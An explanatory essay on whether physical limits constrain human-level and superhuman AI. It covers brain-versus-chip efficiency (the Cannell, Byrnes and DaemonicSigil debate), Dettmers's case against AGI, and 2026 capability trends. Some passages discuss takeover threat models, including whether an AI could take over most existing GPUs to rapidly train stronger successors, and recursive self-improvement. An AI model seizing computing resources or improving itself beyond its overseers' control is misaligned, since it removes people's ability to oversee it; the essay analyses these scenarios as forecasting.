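When an AI system does a task as well as people do, the computing it uses is enough for that task, however much the brain uses. Meta's Llama 3 405B does about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At the 122 to 776 tokens per second that researchers have calculated for a single user, one chain of thought takes 1 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A model that used a trillion weights for each token would need 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s to write 750 tokens per second, the top speed of OpenAI's fast GPT-5.6 service.

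These rates are close to Carlsmith's central guess of 10^15 FLOP/s and millions of times below the limit method's cap of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Language models can now write programs and prove theorems, so far less computing than the cap is enough for much of what people once took as a sign of high intelligence. Even at FP4, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs reaches only a fifth of the cap, and such a site can serve a great many users at once.

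The language model Llama 3 405B has 4 × 10^11 weights, a few hundred to a few thousand times fewer than the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. This is some evidence that counting synapses overestimates what the model's tasks require, although the brain also controls a body and keeps learning throughout life.

The evidence doesn't yet cover everything a brain can do, which was Carlsmith's standard. Where AI systems still do worse than people, they might need more FLOP/s, or they might need better training, more memory or a different design. A single Rubin GPU already does 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so a shortage of FLOP/s is not the obvious explanation.

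Training current AI takes far more computing than the brain-based estimates would suggest. A brain that did the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s would do about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Carlsmith had warned that the computing needed to run a system may be available long before the computing and data needed to train it.

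## Is the brain already close to the physical limits?

The brain uses at least several hundred thousand times more energy than the minimum set by the Landauer limit, but its energy use may be within a factor of about a hundred of the best machine engineers might build from conventional circuits. The engineer Jacob Cannell inferred from the smaller gap that AI hardware will have little room to improve once it matches the brain, which would make a sudden leap in AI's abilities unlikely. The inference is weak whichever gap is right, because electricity is cheap and an AI can use far more of it than a brain can.

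### The two claims

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, claimed that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. His reason, which Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), was that neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can carry another spike. He contrasted this with the enzyme that makes ATP, which may be nearly 100% efficient but has had over 1.5 billion years to evolve.

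Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that the brain is within one or two orders of magnitude of the practical limit for a machine of its size. Cannell cared about this gap because of its implications for a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself until it far surpasses people within days or weeks. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limits, hardware could still improve a millionfold after AI had matched people. This might take two decades at the pace of Moore's law, but an AI that designed its own chips might do it much faster. If the brain is close to the limits, most of the possible hardware improvement will already have happened by the time AI matches it.

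Yudkowsky's figure is, if anything, low as a comparison with the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. By Lennie's energy budget, a single synaptic response uses about five million times that much. But a synapse may do the equivalent of erasing more than one bit, and Cannell's argument depends on how many more.

### Cannell's energy estimate

Cannell started with the energy of a reliable bit, which he took to be 1 electronvolt (eV). That is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, or 39 kT at room temperature. He then treated all hardware, including wires, as a set of tiles about a nanometre across, which is roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron at that energy. In this model each tile of a wire holds a bit and passes it to the next tile, and every step uses up one bit energy. A millimetre of wire has a million tiles, so with the bit energy rounded to 10^-19 joules, sending a bit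 that far costs

10^6 × 10^-19 = 10^-13 joules, or 100 fJ.

With less reliable bits of 0.1 eV and a lot of error correction, the energy needed falls to 10 fJ. Real chips lie within this range, and Dally's rule of thumb is 100 fJ per bit per millimetre. Cannell took the match as strong evidence for the model.

He applied the same figure to the brain. It has about a billion metres of nerve fibre, which is 10^18 nanometres, and he assumed that each fibre carries 10 bits a second on average. At 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, the wiring needs at least 1 watt.

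For the synapses, Cannell counted 10^14 events a second and treated each as one to ten 8-bit multiplications. An analog signal made of N particles fluctuates by about √N, so telling 256 levels apart takes about 256², or 65,000 particles. He rounded this up to 100,000 and noted that about as many ions cross the membrane in a typical synaptic event. At 0.1 eV per particle, the brain's multiplications would take 0.16 to 1.6 watts. Wires and synapses together then need between one and three watts, compared with the 10 watts he allowed for the whole brain.

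One of his figures for reliability is wrong. He gives an error rate of 10^-25 for a 1 eV switch. At that rate, a GPU with 10^10 transistors, each switching 10^9 times a second, would make about two errors a month. But at 1 eV, exp(−E/kT) is exp(−39), or about 10^-17, and the same GPU would make more than a hundred errors a second. Reaching 10^-25 requires about 1.5 eV. The mistake doesn't weaken his conclusion, since raising the minimum energy by half would put the brain slightly closer to the limit.

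### Size and heat

Cannell estimated that the brain's radius is at most 100 times larger than its parts require, and more likely 10 times. A smaller brain would need less energy for wiring but have less surface through which to lose heat. He divided 10 watts of heat by a brain surface of 0.01 square metres, which gives 1,000 watts per square metre, about the same as strong sunlight. If the surface could lose this heat only by radiation, its temperature would settle near the boiling point of water. With the same power, a brain a tenth of the width would reach about 1,180 K, and one a hundredth of the width about 3,750 K. He concluded that the brain is as large as it is partly because it needs to be cooled.

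This may be true of animals, but we can infer little from it about machines. A one-litre sphere has a surface area of nearly 0.05 square metres, five times Cannell's figure. More importantly, as a commenter on the article pointed out, neither brains nor chips lose heat mainly by radiation. Cannell replied that he had used the radiating temperature only to show what would happen without active cooling.

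With active cooling, an engineer could build something far more compact than the human brain. Even with his figure for surface area, a brain shrunk tenfold in each dimension would give off 10 watts per square centimetre, while an H100 gives off up to 86. A brain shrunk a hundredfold would give off 1,000, somewhat more than the 790 that Tuckerman and Pease's water channels removed.

### Speed and the number of steps

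Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second. Computers are about a million times faster on both measures, with signals that can travel at about half the speed of light. Cannell noted that a signal in either can cover about 10 centimetres per step, so both seem well matched to their size. The comparison works for a circuit board but not for a chip, where a signal at Dally's 0.4 nanoseconds per millimetre covers only 2.5 millimetres in one tick of a 1 GHz clock.

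Cannell explained the brain's slowness by its energy budget. Even at the brain's 0.07 volts, a digital circuit could switch millions of times a second. But power rises in proportion to speed, so a brain that uses 10 watts at 1 kHz would use 10 kilowatts at 1 MHz and 10 megawatts at 1 GHz. A designer with a fixed power budget must therefore trade memory size against speed, and the brain has a huge memory that works slowly. Cannell put its storage at about 10^15 bits, from 2 × 10^14 synapses at 5 bits each, and estimated that a person takes in about the same amount of compressed sensory data in a lifetime.

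He also argued that the brain wastes few steps. People recognise objects and make other quick judgements in a tenth of a second to a second. Each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so a judgement takes between a dozen and a hundred stages. He inferred from this that no AI on ordinary hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware at the same clock rate.

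That conclusion doesn't follow, because evolution could only find methods that suit slow parts. A commenter gave the example of calculating a sine. A program allowed two clock ticks needs a giant table of answers, one allowed ten needs a smaller table, and one allowed 200 needs no table. A brain that has to answer within a hundred steps can't use the third method, even if it would save a lot of memory. Yudkowsky had made a similar point, that some tasks need far fewer resources on a machine that can do a billion operations in a row.

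Cannell replied that strictly serial machines waste most of their circuitry, and that counting operations makes them look better than they are because it ignores the energy needed to fetch data from distant memory. Both points are true of large workloads, and today's AI chips are highly parallel. But an AI could use a parallel processor for most of its work and a fast serial one for the rest, as the same commenter suggested.

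### Is a wire a row of tiles?

The strongest objections were to the tile model. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, pointed out that moving a bit has no minimum energy in principle, and that a wire does not pass a bit along one nanometre at a time.

When a transistor raises the voltage of a wire 100 micrometres long over 0.1 nanoseconds, the signal travels so fast that the whole wire rises together. Neighbouring parts of the wire never hold different values, so there is nothing to erase. The Landauer limit would apply at every tile if the wire were a row of tiles that each copied a new bit over an old one. Each copy would then lose information, because four possible combinations of old and new values (00, 01, 10 and 11) would become two (00 and 11).

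In a longer wire, the far end lags behind, but the charge still spreads smoothly, without any copying. Repeaters do copy the bit, but even the fastest arrangement for a 10 mm wire has only 22 pieces. The tile model implies ten million copies for the same wire.

A wire loses the energy used to charge its capacitance, which is proportional to the square of the voltage. Byrnes calculated that a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be 20 times stronger than the thermal noise on a typical wire, while ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably. Chips use the higher voltage for both transistors and wires, so their wires lose roughly a million times more energy than they need to keep the signal well above the noise.

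Noise on a capacitor also shows why length sets no minimum. The random voltage is typically √(kT/C), so a signal 20 times as large has an energy of

C × V² = C × 400 × kT/C = 400 kT,

which is 1.7 × 10^-18 joules. The capacitance cancels out. A longer wire has more capacitance but less noise voltage, and the least energy for a clear signal stays the same.

A commenter on Byrnes's article traced the tiles to work by the engineers Cavin and Zhirnov, who had used them for a different purpose. They were modelling a chip with switches packed as tightly as possible, where each switch passes its output to about four others. The energy they assigned to the wiring tiles was the energy needed to copy the output reliably to those switches. For long wires they used the ordinary capacitance formula.

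### Testing the model at other voltages

The tile model agrees with real chips, which needs explaining if the model is wrong. The model implies that a wire holds one electron per volt for every 1.23 nanometres, or 1.3 × 10^-10 farads per metre, and a commenter's textbook estimate for a simple wire gave the same figure. Cannell thought the chance of a coincidence was practically zero. Byrnes attributed the agreement to dimensional analysis. Two electrons a nanometre apart have an electrical energy of 1.4 eV, so almost any formula that combines one electron, one volt and one nanometre gives roughly the capacitance of a real wire.

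Energy is proportional to the voltage in the tile model and to the square of the voltage in the capacitance formula. The table uses a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. The lower energy figure from the capacitance formula is for one change of value, and the higher is for a full cycle.

| Signal voltage | Tile model (fJ per bit per mm) | Capacitance formula (fJ per bit per mm) |
|---|---|---|
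| 1 V | 100 | 100–200 |
| 0.5 V | 50 | 25–50 |
| 0.1 V | 10 | 1–2 |
| 0.01 V | impossible, since noise would swamp each tile | 0.01–0.02 |

Cannell's own figures imply tiles about 3 nanometres wide at 0.1 volts, which would lower the tile model's prediction to about 5 fJ. That is still more than twice the capacitance formula's result.

Measurements from chips don't settle the question. Cannell cites a link with reduced voltage swings that Park and colleagues built on a 45 nm process in 2013, which used 40.4 fJ per bit per millimetre. That figure probably includes the repeaters as well as the wire. A wire that swings by 0.1 volts but draws its charge from a 1-volt supply uses 20 fJ by the capacitance formula, so 40 fJ is compatible with either model. A clean test would need a wire with its own low-voltage supply.

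Cables give a much clearer answer. A physicist who posts as spxtr worked out the heat lost in 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable, and Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the calculation:

1. Send 1 watt of signal into the cable. By its specification, about a tenth comes out at the far end and 0.9 watts becomes heat.
2. With 5 GHz of bandwidth and only thermal noise, Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel allows about 160 billion bits a second.
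3. Divide 0.9 watts by 1.6 × 10^11 bits a second and by 100,000 millimetres. The loss is about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, which spxtr gave as 0.05.

This is about 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure of 10 fJ. No real equipment reaches Shannon's limit, but ordinary links also use less energy than the tile model predicts. Another commenter noted that 10-gigabit Ethernet can run over 100 metres of copper with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is at most 5 fJ per bit per millimetre, including all the electronics, at a signal level of 2.5 volts. The tile model predicts 250 fJ per bit per millimetre at that voltage.

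Circuit boards give a similar result. According to Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work*, a 1-volt signal delivers 10 milliwatts to a standard 100-ohm line. At 112 billion bits a second, each bit carries about 90 fJ, so a 100 mm connection can't lose more than 0.9 fJ per bit per millimetre, while the tile model predicts 100 fJ.

### Cannell's replies

Cannell replied in a comment on Byrnes's article that he had never meant to include thick cables. He regretted using the word "fundamental" and said he meant a trade-off between energy and space. A designer can save energy by using much larger wires, or light, but neither fits between the densely packed parts of a chip or a brain. He also pointed out that evolution and chip makers had independently arrived at similar figures. The thinnest nerve fibres use about 100 fJ per millimetre, and those with a thick insulating sheath use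 about 5 fJ, which makes them as efficient as an Ethernet cable and far thinner.

There is a real trade-off, but it differs from the one in the tile model. Dense on-chip wires also obey the capacitance formula, and engineers could run them at much lower voltages if they had a switch sensitive enough to read the signal. Byrnes describes several candidates. One is a tiny mechanical relay whose moving arm could carry the charge of 1,000 electrons. Each millivolt would then act on the arm as strongly as a volt acts on a single electron, so thermal noise would not trigger the relay. Another is a microscopic converter in front of each transistor that steps up the voltage.

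None of these is close to working on a commercial chip, and Byrnes didn't expect that to change soon. He and Cannell therefore expected much the same from chips over the next several years. They disagreed about whether the obstacle was physics or manufacturing, which matters a great deal for a claim about what a highly capable AI could eventually build.

### Erasing and multiplying

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, disputes the other half of the energy estimate. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but the laboratory tests of the Landauer limit showed that erasing the bit need not turn all of the barrier's energy into heat. Counting the full 1 eV overstates the minimum by a factor of about 50.

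Cannell supported the 1 eV figure by quoting Michael Frank, a reversible-computing researcher, who had written that any reliable irreversible device must lose about that much energy per operation. Frank later commented on DaemonicSigil's *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, explaining that he had been describing conventional designs. He agreed that slower methods can lose less energy in theory, though most analyses leave out the energy needed to control them.

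DaemonicSigil also asked why the brain's multiplications should be analog. Cannell's method takes about 6,000 eV for an 8-bit multiplication. A digital multiplier has to erase at most the 16 bits of its inputs, which takes about 0.32 eV at the Landauer limit. Yudkowsky made the same complaint in the online discussion, arguing that if analog multiplication needs tens of thousands of particles, biology should be rated lower for using it.

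The 0.32 eV figure is for a multiplier that does nearly all its intermediate steps reversibly, a design Cannell had excluded. But his position is hard to defend even for conventional circuits. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier that performs 120 switching operations at 61 kT each would use about 190 eV. The brain's 10 watts, divided among 10^14 synaptic events a second, come to about 620,000 eV per event, or 3,300 times as much.

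That comparison understates the brain's efficiency, because a synapse also stores its weight, adjusts it and helps to carry the signal. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the best possible CMOS chip, which includes the wires inside the arithmetic unit, is about 5,200 eV per 8-bit operation. The brain uses 120 times as much per synaptic event. So if one synaptic event is equivalent to one 8-bit operation, Cannell's one or two orders of magnitude is a reasonable guess for conventional chips. If an event is equivalent to much less, the brain is further from the limit.

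In a reply to DaemonicSigil, Cannell agreed that he should always say "limits for conventional computation". His 2023 follow-up distinguished two meanings of Yudkowsky's claim. He accepted that the brain is a million times above the limit for ideal reversible computers, but thought it was mistaken to claim that someone could build a machine as intelligent as the brain that used a millionth of the energy without giving up speed, compactness or anything else. Much of the disagreement about physics disappears once both sides specify which machines they mean.

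### Which constraints are real?

Gietelink Oldenziel set up the prize contest because he thought experts needed to check the argument. It drew more than a hundred technical comments, and Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil won $150 each. Gietelink Oldenziel had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but he ended the contest much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He described himself as a layman and judged the entries on whether they added something new, so his change of mind is weak evidence compared with the cable calculations.

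The trade-off among speed, memory and energy is the best supported, because it depends only on the energy ordinarily needed to move data. Suppose a machine stores 10^15 bits of weights an average of 3 centimetres from its processors. At 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, reading them all once takes 3,000 joules, and doing so 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this by storing each weight in the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel. Cannell estimated that a GPU of 2021 had enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed but less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding one network would therefore take about a thousand GPUs, which could then run about a thousand copies of it. AI companies now do much the same when they serve many users from one set of weights.

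Noise also limits how thin an axon, or nerve fibre, can be. Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that a spike travels along an axon by opening channels in its membrane. Ions flow in and change the voltage, which opens the next channels along. But channels also open at random. In a normal axon a random opening has no serious effect, because the channel closes before many ions get in. In a much thinner axon, a single open channel could often set off a false spike. Axons seem to have evolved to be almost as thin as they can be without this happening.

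An axon, unlike a metal wire, rebuilds its signal at each step, so the tile model describes nerves better than chips. But the noise limit comes from ion channels, which copper wires don't have. A commenter on Cannell's article estimated that replacing the salty fluid inside insulated fibres with copper would cut the energy per signal by a factor of about 12. Copper conducts a hundred million times better than the fluid, so the core could be far thinner and the insulation thicker, which lowers the capacitance. (Copper is toxic to cells, and the design would need a way to turn ion currents into electron currents.) Cannell replied that changing the material couldn't help because the brain's wiring was already near the limit, but this is true only if the tile model is correct.

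Cannell's prediction about chip efficiency has held up fairly well. He expected conventional chips to improve less than tenfold in energy efficiency, and NVIDIA's Rubin is only 1.2 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits. His estimate that 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second would match the brain is also close to what today's language models use for a single chain of thought.

### From efficiency to takeoff

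Suppose that Cannell is right about the brain, and that a human-level AI runs on hardware that uses 1,000 times as much power. That is 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs

20 × $0.10 = $2 an hour,

which is less than the minimum wage in most rich countries. The brain had to be efficient because food was scarce and cooling was difficult. A commenter compared it with a bird, which flies a long way on few calories. Aeroplanes overtook birds by burning cheap fuel, without ever matching their efficiency.

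Cannell largely conceded this. He estimated that an early human-level AI would need about 1 kilowatt, which would cost $2,000 a year including cooling, while renting the hardware would cost $5,000 to $20,000. Energy would therefore probably not be a tight limit on the first such systems, but he expected it to limit their number later. Five terawatts, more than the world now generates as electricity, could run 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. But that many tireless workers of human ability, with the best copied as often as needed, would already transform the world, so this is a weak limit on what AI could do.

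Cannell's better argument against a sudden hardware takeoff doesn't depend on the brain. New chips take months or years to design and make, so an AI could get far more computing power within days only by taking over existing machines. In 2023 Cannell counted fewer than a million high-end GPUs in the world, which could together do about 10^26 FLOP a day. He assumed that training a human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP and that each further level of ability takes ten times more. If human level takes 10^26 FLOP, training an AI one level above it would take more than a week on all of those GPUs. If human level takes 10^24, training an AI two levels above it would take about a day. He thought it unlikely that an AI could get control of most of the GPUs.

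The supply of chips has since grown enormously. By the end of 2027, Microsoft's Fairwater site alone should be able to perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP a day, more than Cannell's figure for the whole world. An AI company could then run such an experiment on its own machines, without hacking or renting any others. The time needed to build chips still limits how fast the total supply can grow, but it no longer restricts a single project to a small amount of computing.

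That leaves software, which can improve without new chips. Cannell argued that evolution and AI researchers had both arrived at neural networks after long searches, so a method thousands of times better probably doesn't exist. In the discussion under DaemonicSigil's article, he described this argument as "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware. A critic replied that his evidence covered little beyond vision, where the brain is unusually good, and that he had no comparable argument for general reasoning. Limits on energy per operation can't settle whether much better software is possible, because they don't determine how many operations a piece of reasoning needs.

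## Do physical limits rule out human-level or superhuman AI?

No known physical limit rules out human-level AI. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers published the best-known recent argument that one does in December 2025. He is right that memory limits chip performance, but he doesn't estimate how much computing such an AI needs, so his argument can't show that machines will fall short. Some forecasts of runaway self-improvement err in the other direction by omitting any limit from energy, chips or delay.

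### Dettmers's case against AGI

Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let AI models run at low precision. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he complained that people discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an abstract idea and forget that computing is physical. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moving data limits a computer more than arithmetic does. A company could easily build a chip that does 10^19 FLOP/s, but no memory could keep it supplied.
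2. GPUs have stopped improving in ways that matter. Their performance for the price levelled off around 2018, and later gains came from steps that nobody can repeat, such as matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Better ways of linking the GPUs in a rack will run out in 2026 or 2027.
3. Linear progress needs exponential resources. Better GPUs used to pay for this growth, but now developers have to pay for it themselves.
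4. Scaling, which means training larger models with more computing, therefore has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

He considered the transformer, the design behind most language models, close to physically optimal, so he didn't expect a better design to help much. In his view, even a superintelligent AI would face the same diminishing returns. It could fill gaps in what people can do but could not set off runaway self-improvement.

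Dettmers also counted a system as AGI only if it could do everything people can do, including physical work, which he called the largest part of the economy. He expected robots to have little effect because data from the physical world is expensive to collect, factories are already automated, and many remaining jobs, such as folding laundry, aren't worth automating.

He gave the example of a pregnant woman, who has to feed two brains, and argued that her gut could not absorb enough food if human brains were any larger. He concluded that human intelligence has reached a physical limit and that computers are close to their own. But a limit on digestion doesn't apply to machines. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site for Rubin GPUs draws as much power as five million brains.

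### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on GPU software at Together AI, replied within a week. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his case, leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often used only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic rate, and models answering users often used less than 10%. Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware, because developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips. The results of training on clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to appear.

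With utilization at 20%, improving it could increase useful compute at most fivefold. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so even perfect utilization would provide a one-time gain equal to about one year of growth.

Low utilization when models answer users is harder to interpret. The arithmetic circuits are idle mainly because they are waiting for data from memory, so Fu's figure also supports Dettmers's first premise. Operators can recover some of the lost capacity, but they need larger batches or speculative decoding to do it.

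Fu's point about the lag is stronger because it doesn't depend on new technology. If the models on sale had not yet been trained on the newest chips, they couldn't be evidence that progress had hit a hardware limit.

Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* According to the episode's description, they still disagreed about hardware but agreed that AI's effect depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Fu said that AI agents could already help with GPU kernels, the finely tuned programs that run on a GPU, which he considered the hardest test. Dettmers advised people to use agents or be left behind.

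### Did GPUs stop improving?

Dettmers is right that memory is a bottleneck. When an H100 generates text for one user, its arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.3% of the time. But he overstates the problem when he says the difficulty of moving data grows with the square of the distance. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its length, and so is the delay if the wire has repeaters.

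His second premise is nearly right for arithmetic at a fixed precision, since Rubin is only 1.2 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits. But Rubin's memory delivers 5.7 times as many bytes per second as the H100's, and 1.7 times as many per joule at the chips' rated power. If data movement limits AI, as Dettmers argues, this improvement matters more than the one in arithmetic.

Tests in 2026 gave very different figures for the improvement over Blackwell, the previous generation:

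- **Training:** ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that each Rubin GPU was up to twice as fast as one in NVIDIA's GB300 system on a standard set of industry tests. If a GB300 GPU draws 1,400 watts, this is a gain of about 1.2 times per joule.
- **A customer's coding agents:** According to iXBT's *Покупать физический сервер необязательно* (2026), the software company Cognition produced up to 4.8 times as many tokens with Rubin as with a GB200 system. In reinforcement learning, each GPU did 3.8 times as much work.
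- **NVIDIA's own measurements:** Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, gives up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on coding agents.
- **Revenue:** Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Rubin would earn 39% more per gigawatt than the best GB300 setup.

The choice of speed explains much of the difference between the last two. If a test requires a speed that the older system can barely reach, that system can serve very few users at once, and the ratio becomes very large. At 170 tokens per second for each user, SemiAnalysis found that Rubin produced up to 67 times as much per dollar. An operator who could choose the best setup for each system would see a much smaller gain. Even so, 39% in one generation is a meaningful improvement, and it came mostly from better data movement and system design, where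 Dettmers expected gains to run out soon.

### Does progress need exponential resources?

Scaling laws support a version of the third premise. Each time developers multiply training compute by ten, a language model's prediction error falls by a roughly constant fraction, so each further reduction of that size takes more compute than the last. But this doesn't show that progress must stop soon, because the resources have also been growing exponentially.

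The world's 8-bit AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If chips became 1.4 times as efficient in that year, the remaining growth of about 1.9-fold came from using more power. So if efficiency stopped improving, capacity could still nearly double each year for as long as companies could add chips and electricity at the same pace. The estimated ceiling for CMOS chips, about 300 times Rubin's 4-bit efficiency, limits operations per joule but not the total number of operations.

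That growth can't go on forever. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that by 2030 the supply of ASML's chip-printing machines would become the tightest limit on AI computing, which it might hold to about 200 gigawatts a year. This is a better kind of argument than Dettmers's because Patel specifies a bottleneck, a quantity and a date. But a limit on how much computing the industry can supply wouldn't show that AGI needs more.

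Software can also get more from the same chips. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Between May 2024 and 2026, volunteers made 82 improvements that cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. The evaluation group METR estimated that a 1% speedup took roughly 16 hours of work. At that rate, the whole gain would have taken about 350 such steps and 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's work. If each 1% speedup always took the same amount of work, linear effort would bring exponential progress. However, both METR's estimate and the extrapolation from small models to large ones are uncertain.

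Dettmers's own work provides another example of improvement that didn't require a better chip. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes a model with 8 billion weights that at first solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model often looked up function names that were slightly wrong. Dettmers wrote software that found the nearest real name, which raised the score to 7%. Making sure that the model's commands ended properly raised it to 14%, and further changes raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored at the time.

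In the 2025 essay, Dettmers noted that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai had reached the frontier without huge resources. He meant this as a warning to investors in data centres. But if better methods can replace a large amount of hardware, progress could continue after hardware scaling ends.

### The missing number

Even if all four of Dettmers's premises were true, AGI could still happen, because he does not estimate the minimum computing it requires or the maximum that anyone could supply. His premises are compatible with the models of 2027 being good enough and with their being a thousand times too small.

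Adding physical work to the definition doesn't fill this gap, because the obstacles he gives for robots are expensive data and weak demand, not limits on circuits. If the definition covers only mental work, his remarks about robots don't apply.

He had made a similar argument in a 2015 blog post, where he estimated that the brain does about 10^21 FLOP/s and concluded that computers were nowhere near matching it. Just over a decade later, NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site reaches 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, although only at its peak rate and with 4-bit numbers.

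Dettmers's estimate also describes what the brain does, which may be far more than intelligence needs. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gave a 75% chance that one high-end retail GPU of the time could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming developers had already spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. Such a GPU does roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, ten million times less than Dettmers's estimate for the brain. Byrnes admitted to not knowing the answer, and nobody has yet run such an AGI on one GPU. Until someone narrows this range, a forecast of available computing can't show whether AGI is possible.

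### What happened in 2026

METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It also reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year.

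In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the tenfold pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing. Spending on one kind of training can grow faster than the total budget only while it is a small part of that budget. There had been no slowdown by November 2026.

Time horizons are an imperfect measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes early growth look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't explain the rise from 1 hour to 27, which is above the 2-to-30-minute range.

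Progress was also slower where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found a clear acceleration since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but its data mainly covered programming and mathematics.

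Company data suggest that agents' abilities are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents would therefore have a 50% success rate on tasks a little over two hours long, about a tenth of the length at which they reach that rate on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks and influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam also found that the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

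In real research, the same agents were far behind their benchmark scores, but at lower success rates they improved quickly. Doubling a task's length lowered their success rate by about 10 percentage points, and in seven months their success rate rose by about 22 points. That equals roughly two doublings in task length, or one every three and a half months, which is close to METR's rate.

The evidence from 2026 is enough to judge some of the predictions.

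| Prediction | Source | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully | Dettmers | Wrong for AI work overall, nearly right for 16-bit arithmetic per joule |
| Rack-level gains will end in 2026 or 2027 | Dettmers | Gains continued in 2026 |
| Scaling has one or two years left | Dettmers | Computing and capability still growing after one year, second year undecided |
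| Time-horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 | *METR time horizons now 10x year* | No slowdown yet |
| Newer hardware will produce better models | Fu | Models improved, but how much the hardware contributed is unclear |

The third result could still change. Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so progress in 2026 may have come more from better methods than from larger runs. But the largest known run was about a fortieth of the size at which data movement would start to hold back training.

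### Forecasts that leave out the limits

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent August to October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing didn't cause the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to researchers' use of AI, though with great uncertainty. This is evidence against Dettmers's view that AI could do little to speed up its own development.

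Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went much further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away, with "no clear bottlenecks in the way". He acknowledged that the estimates might be wrong or a bottleneck might appear. METR had found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. Anthropic also removed most of the key evidence from the public report, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

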